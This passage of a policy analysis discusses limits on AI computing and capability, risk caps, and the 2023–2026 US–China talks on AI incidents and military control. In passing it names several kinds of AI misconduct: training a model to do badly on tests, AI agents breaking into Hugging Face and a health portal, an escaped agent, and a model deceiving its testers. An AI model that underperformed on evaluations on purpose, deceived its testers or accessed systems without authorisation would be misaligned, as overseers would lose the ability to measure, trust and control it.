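Better methods weaken any limit on computing. The draft agreement for a halt assumes that the computing needed for a given ability has been falling to about a third of its previous level each year. Epoch estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. If that figure is 4.5, the two trends together are equivalent to a 13.5-fold yearly increase in computing. A freeze on the size of training runs would leave only the threefold gain from methods, so progress that would have taken five years would take about 12.

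Automated research, which the July signatories feared, could remove most of the seven extra years gained from a freeze. If AI doubled the speed at which methods improve, they would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the same progress would take about six years even with the freeze. It could take longer, because researchers need computing to test their ideas, so a freeze might also slow the search for better methods.

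A limit set as a fixed share of computing loses its effect even sooner, because companies keep buying chips. Suppose a company cuts the share of its computing that goes to capability research from 50% to 5%, while its total computing grows threefold a year. After about two years, the research has as much computing as it did before the cut. If better methods also make that computing three times as effective each year, the research returns to its old effective level in just over one year.

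AI Futures Project accepts that fixed shares would gain most of the extra time while capabilities are still fairly low, when time is less valuable than it would be later. It therefore wants governments to measure capabilities, perhaps with something like Epoch's index, and tighten the shares if progress is too fast. This brings back a milder form of the measurement problem. An inaccurate index would lead governments to set the share badly, but a company could still tell whether it was obeying the rule.

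### Limits on what comes out

A limit on capability does not weaken as methods improve, because it applies to the result however a developer achieves it. People who expect slow progress would also expect it to restrict them little, while a limit on computing restricts them immediately. But enforcing a capability limit depends entirely on the tests, and a company might train a model to do badly on them. AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and by reviewing the company's research. A developer could also break the limit before anyone tests the model, if a training run produces a more capable model than expected.

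AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk itself. Outside assessors with access to each company would estimate the risk from its work over a coming period, and the company would have to keep that risk below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Three companies operating at that limit for 18 months would together create about a 42% chance of catastrophe. AI Futures Project calls this enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It uses the figure to illustrate what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, starting from a 75% risk at full speed.

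Such a rule would reward a company for using safer methods and let it go faster when it had good evidence of safety. But it depends on the kind of estimate that informed people disagree about most. AI Futures Project would use a weighted average of the assessors' figures. If one assessor put a company's monthly risk at 0.02% and another put it at 2%, equal weights would give 1.01%, and the company would have to slow down. If the less worried assessor had two-thirds of the weight, the average would be 0.68% and the company could carry on. Whoever chose the assessors and their weights would largely decide how fast AI could advance, so rival governments would have as much reason to fight over those choices as over the limit.

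## The talks between the United States and China

The last step in Amodei's plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, depends mainly on China. American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023. By December 2026 they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other about incidents, but not to slow AI development.

### Geneva and the nuclear accord

President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister first raised the subject with their American counterparts at a 2023 meeting in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, they seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. The two countries' delegations met in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's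 national security adviser, thinks Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

The named officials who describe these talks are American, and they disagree about what the Chinese delegates believed. Sullivan thinks China's leaders expect less from artificial general intelligence than Americans do, so losing control of it seems abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and went to Geneva, doubts that they are uninterested in such systems or ignorant of the risks. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it has chosen a different goal. The two governments disagreed about the danger if Sullivan is right, but the Chinese delegates may have been hiding their views to bargain if Remler is.

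The two governments still reached an agreement in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the official statements affirmed only that humans should control the decision to use them.

Neither government had to believe in runaway AI to accept the accord. A general who thinks AI is just unreliable software has as much reason to keep it out of launch decisions as someone who fears superintelligence. Both governments also gave up little by agreeing, since neither had said it wanted a computer to make those decisions. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested.

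### From Mythos to the September summit

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. One official said the channel's form and formality were still undecided. According to NOTUS, Bessent said around the time of the visit that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol that would also cover who gets to use the technology.

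AI then became part of the trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic consultations a few days before Xi visited Washington in September.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel after that summit. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. Beijing later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

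The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". But according to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and China's statement called the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Four days after the summit statement, he signed an order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the old term. American officials therefore use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use it for systems that greatly exceed human abilities. Under the official meaning, an "SI incident" could be any AI failure, even a chatbot giving the wrong train times, whereas under the researchers' meaning the channel would cover no existing system. The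 negotiators presumably intend something in between, but the term doesn't make clear what.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on superintelligence. He added that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

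The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). By his account, a person must take part in "any military decisions" made by SI, and SI must not act on its own in "major military actions". The first rule would require a person to take part even in shooting down a missile headed for a ship, when there may be only seconds to respond, while the second might never apply to such a case.

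VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this understanding. Chinese accounts are broader. Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The official Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. Xi's words fit Bessent's version, but they do not confirm that Xi accepted a rule about military decisions.

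According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Keeping a human involved may also be a weak safeguard. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A commander who approves every recommendation within two seconds adds almost no judgement to the decision.

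By early December it was unclear whether the dialogue and the channel were operating. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* cites a South China Morning Post report that Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami later in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

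### What a warning channel could do

A channel for warnings is useful even to governments that disagree completely about superintelligence, because it helps them tell an accident from an attack. Suppose an AI agent from China shuts down an American power company's computers. Washington at first thinks a deliberate attack by Beijing is as likely as an accident in which a company lost control of its agent. It expects that Beijing would report 90% of accidents through the channel, and would falsely report 30% of deliberate attacks as accidents. If a report arrives, Washington should lower its estimate of the probability of a deliberate attack from 50% to 25%. If no report arrives, Washington should raise that estimate to 88%.

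The benefit depends on trust. If Washington thought Beijing would send a false report after 90% of its attacks, Washington would learn nothing from a report. A channel can also make an innocent government look guilty if that government learns about accidents too slowly. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own test days after Hugging Face had detected it. If the agents had hit a Chinese hospital instead, Washington could not have reported the accident in time, and Beijing might have taken its silence as a sign that the attack was deliberate.

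Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks a likely trigger for notification is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

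These suggestions would have quite different effects:

| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm | Accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Report | Probably no report | Report |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a government health portal in Australia, as happened in 2026 | No report | Probably no report | Depends on what the agent was doing |
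| An escaped agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Report | Report | Depends on where the agent came from |
| A model deceives its testers but never leaves the laboratory | No report | No report | Report |

The last case provides the most evidence about whether people can control AI, and only the broadest trigger covers it. A government would also least like to report this case, because doing so would give a rival information about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. A channel that covered only visible harm would be easier to set up but would provide little early warning of a loss of control.

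### Testing practice and risk levels

The governments could also compare how they test models. A government that worries about terrorists and one that worries about runaway AI both need to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks is the "low-hanging fruit". Sharing methods is easier than sharing results, because results show who is ahead. But some methods are sensitive too, because a method that finds a model's weaknesses can also be used to attack it.

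Neither the statements nor the officials' remarks specify a capability at which training should slow. The Chinese scholar Liu Chong argues that no single red line of this kind can last, and that governments should instead match their responses to the level of risk.

Experience suggests that technical thresholds can become outdated. Anthropic dropped one of its first triggers, a model's ability to copy itself, after about a year, and a fixed perplexity limit would also lose some of its meaning over time. The limits that seem most likely to last concern what people do with AI. A rule that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons will mean much the same in ten years, however capable the models are.

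Matching responses to levels of risk would also reduce the effect of some disagreements. Suppose one government puts the chance that a new model could escape human control at 10% and the other puts it at 40%. If they had agreed only to halt training above 25%, the first would see no duty to act and the second would demand a halt. If they had instead agreed to notify each other above 5%, test the model jointly above 20% and halt training above 50%, both would accept notification and neither would demand a halt, so they would disagree only about joint testing.

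The scheme doesn't settle the hardest dispute, because the governments would still disagree about a halt if their estimates were 40% and 60%. They would also have to define three boundaries instead of one, and a government that disliked the next response could argue that the risk was one level lower. OpenAI, for example, released a restricted version of Astra after placing the model at the Critical level. A fixed threshold makes it harder to disguise a breach as a judgement about severity. The two approaches could be combined, with levels for early measures and a few fixed prohibitions on use.

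### The objections to slowing down

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle superintelligence. He calls the technology almost completely good but says it has some bad elements that people have to watch. Bessent's reason is that American companies need to keep their lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He says attackers are already using those models.

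Bessent accepts that AI is dangerous and treats the danger as a reason to develop it faster. As in Tan's model, a state that considers its own systems safer than its rival's can believe it protects everyone by developing advanced AI first.

In China, the clearest objections have come from advisers. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". His reason was that China should not accept restrictions "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI development strategy, said that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests. He regards AI as an engineering system that people build, and he cited aviation as a field where strict safety rules and innovation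 coexist.

Neither Gao nor Gong speaks for the government, but both accept some restraint. Gao would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong wants companies to have to report incidents, and wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Gao's restrictions would cover much of what worries Amodei, but a regulator would have to recognise which systems they apply to. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits set for it.

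The chip dispute strengthens the Chinese suspicion of a trap. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Amodei's plan would keep such restrictions during a slowdown, and its terms would tend to preserve the American lead. Someone who fully accepted his account of the danger could still refuse the terms for that reason.

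American officials have a similar fear. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing argues that it deserves easier terms because it is behind, as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. Washington later concluded that such agreements had hurt American companies.

### Whether it will take a disaster

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published the paper in March, two months before the Beijing summit. They argue that better summits cannot break the deadlock, because the United States has no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspectors who need access to its models and training processes. In their view, a crisis would make doing nothing more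 harmful, shorten the time for decisions and weaken those who can block them.

Their precedents include the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, which led to new international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new rules for banks. They don't want a crisis, and they don't expect one to produce good rules automatically. They cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as one warning. They therefore advise governments to draft treaties, agree on red lines and set up back-channels before a crisis happens.

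Events since March count against the strongest reading of this argument. No disaster occurred, but American officials trace the renewed talks to a model that its developer had withheld from general release. The September agreement came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, though neither government has said that the attack caused it. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. The United States and China have agreed to the outline of a similar arrangement for AI without a disaster on that scale. The hotline between Washington and Moscow also followed a near miss, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

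But Wilkinson and colleagues are mainly concerned with binding, enforceable rules, and they accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas. The 2026 agreements are limited, narrow and unenforceable. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks they may be close to the most the two countries can agree to, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Visible incidents have been enough to start talks, but it is unclear whether they can lead to restraint that requires sacrifice.

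A crisis might not be enough either, if Tan is right that a limited disaster would not slow a race by itself. An attack by an escaped agent might also look like an act of war, which could end the talks. And if people cannot recover from the first serious loss of control, nobody will be able to apply the lesson. Most of the preparations Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would be useful even without a disaster, so governments can adopt them whether or not they accept the prediction.

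### Uncertainty, rivalry and inspection

One way to estimate how much of the obstacle is uncertainty is to ask what would remain if both governments agreed on the danger. In the earlier example, a winner gets 1, each side loses 5 in a disaster, and a joint pause is worth 0.8 in total, or 0.4 to each of two equal rivals. If the United States instead had an 80% chance of winning a race, and perfect inspection made cheating impossible, the two sides could divide the value of the pause equally or in proportion to their chances of winning, which would give the United States 0.64 and China 0.16.

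| Agreed chance of disaster if anyone races | US payoff if both race | China's payoff if both race | Who would sign an equal pause? | Who would sign a pause that keeps the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.15 | Only China | Only China |
| 5% | 0.51 | −0.06 | Only China | Both |
| 10% | 0.22 | −0.32 | Both | Both |

At a 1% risk, the United States would rather race than accept any of these terms. At 5%, both countries would gain from a pause but would probably argue over its terms, even though they agreed completely about the danger. At 10%, both would accept either division.

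Without inspection, the terms of a pause also affect who would cheat. If a side that races alone is sure to win, racing secretly is worth 0.70 at a 5% risk, more than either side gets from either kind of pause. An equal pause can hold without inspection when the risk is above the break-even level of 10%. A pause that keeps the American lead can hold without inspection only above 14%, because China gets less from it and so has more to gain by cheating. The terms Washington would find easiest to accept would therefore need the most inspection.

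Distrust also makes it harder to agree on the danger. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of a serious loss of control at 10%, and expects Washington to warn it 90% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. A warning should then raise Beijing's estimate to 50%. If Beijing instead thinks Washington would warn it 80% of the time even without any danger, to hold China back, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 11%. Americans discount Chinese statements in a similar way. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese technology policy, says people in his field wonder whether China's stated focus on applications hides a secret AGI programme.

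This may explain why Mythos seems to have influenced Beijing when the arguments in Geneva did not. A company that withholds a valuable product gives up money, and one that admits its agents attacked another company damages its reputation. Neither has much reason to do so just to mislead China. Evidence that hurts whoever reveals it will probably do more to reduce the governments' disagreement about danger than another exchange of views.

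Uncertainty about the danger seems to have been a smaller obstacle than rivalry and distrust. It did not prevent the nuclear accord or the announcement of an incident channel, both of which required little of either country. As for restraint that would require more, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Beijing has complained about chips and American motives, and has also questioned whether the threat is real. These objections would remain if both governments put the risk at 5%, though perhaps not if they put it at 20%.

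The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how destructive nuclear weapons were, but they still relied on satellites to check each other's compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the photographs don't reveal what its chips are training. Inspectors with access to the models and training processes could find out, but Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept such access. In the example above, agreeing that the risk is 5% would not by itself be enough for a pause, but a method of checking training runs without exposing the models would make one possible at that level of risk.
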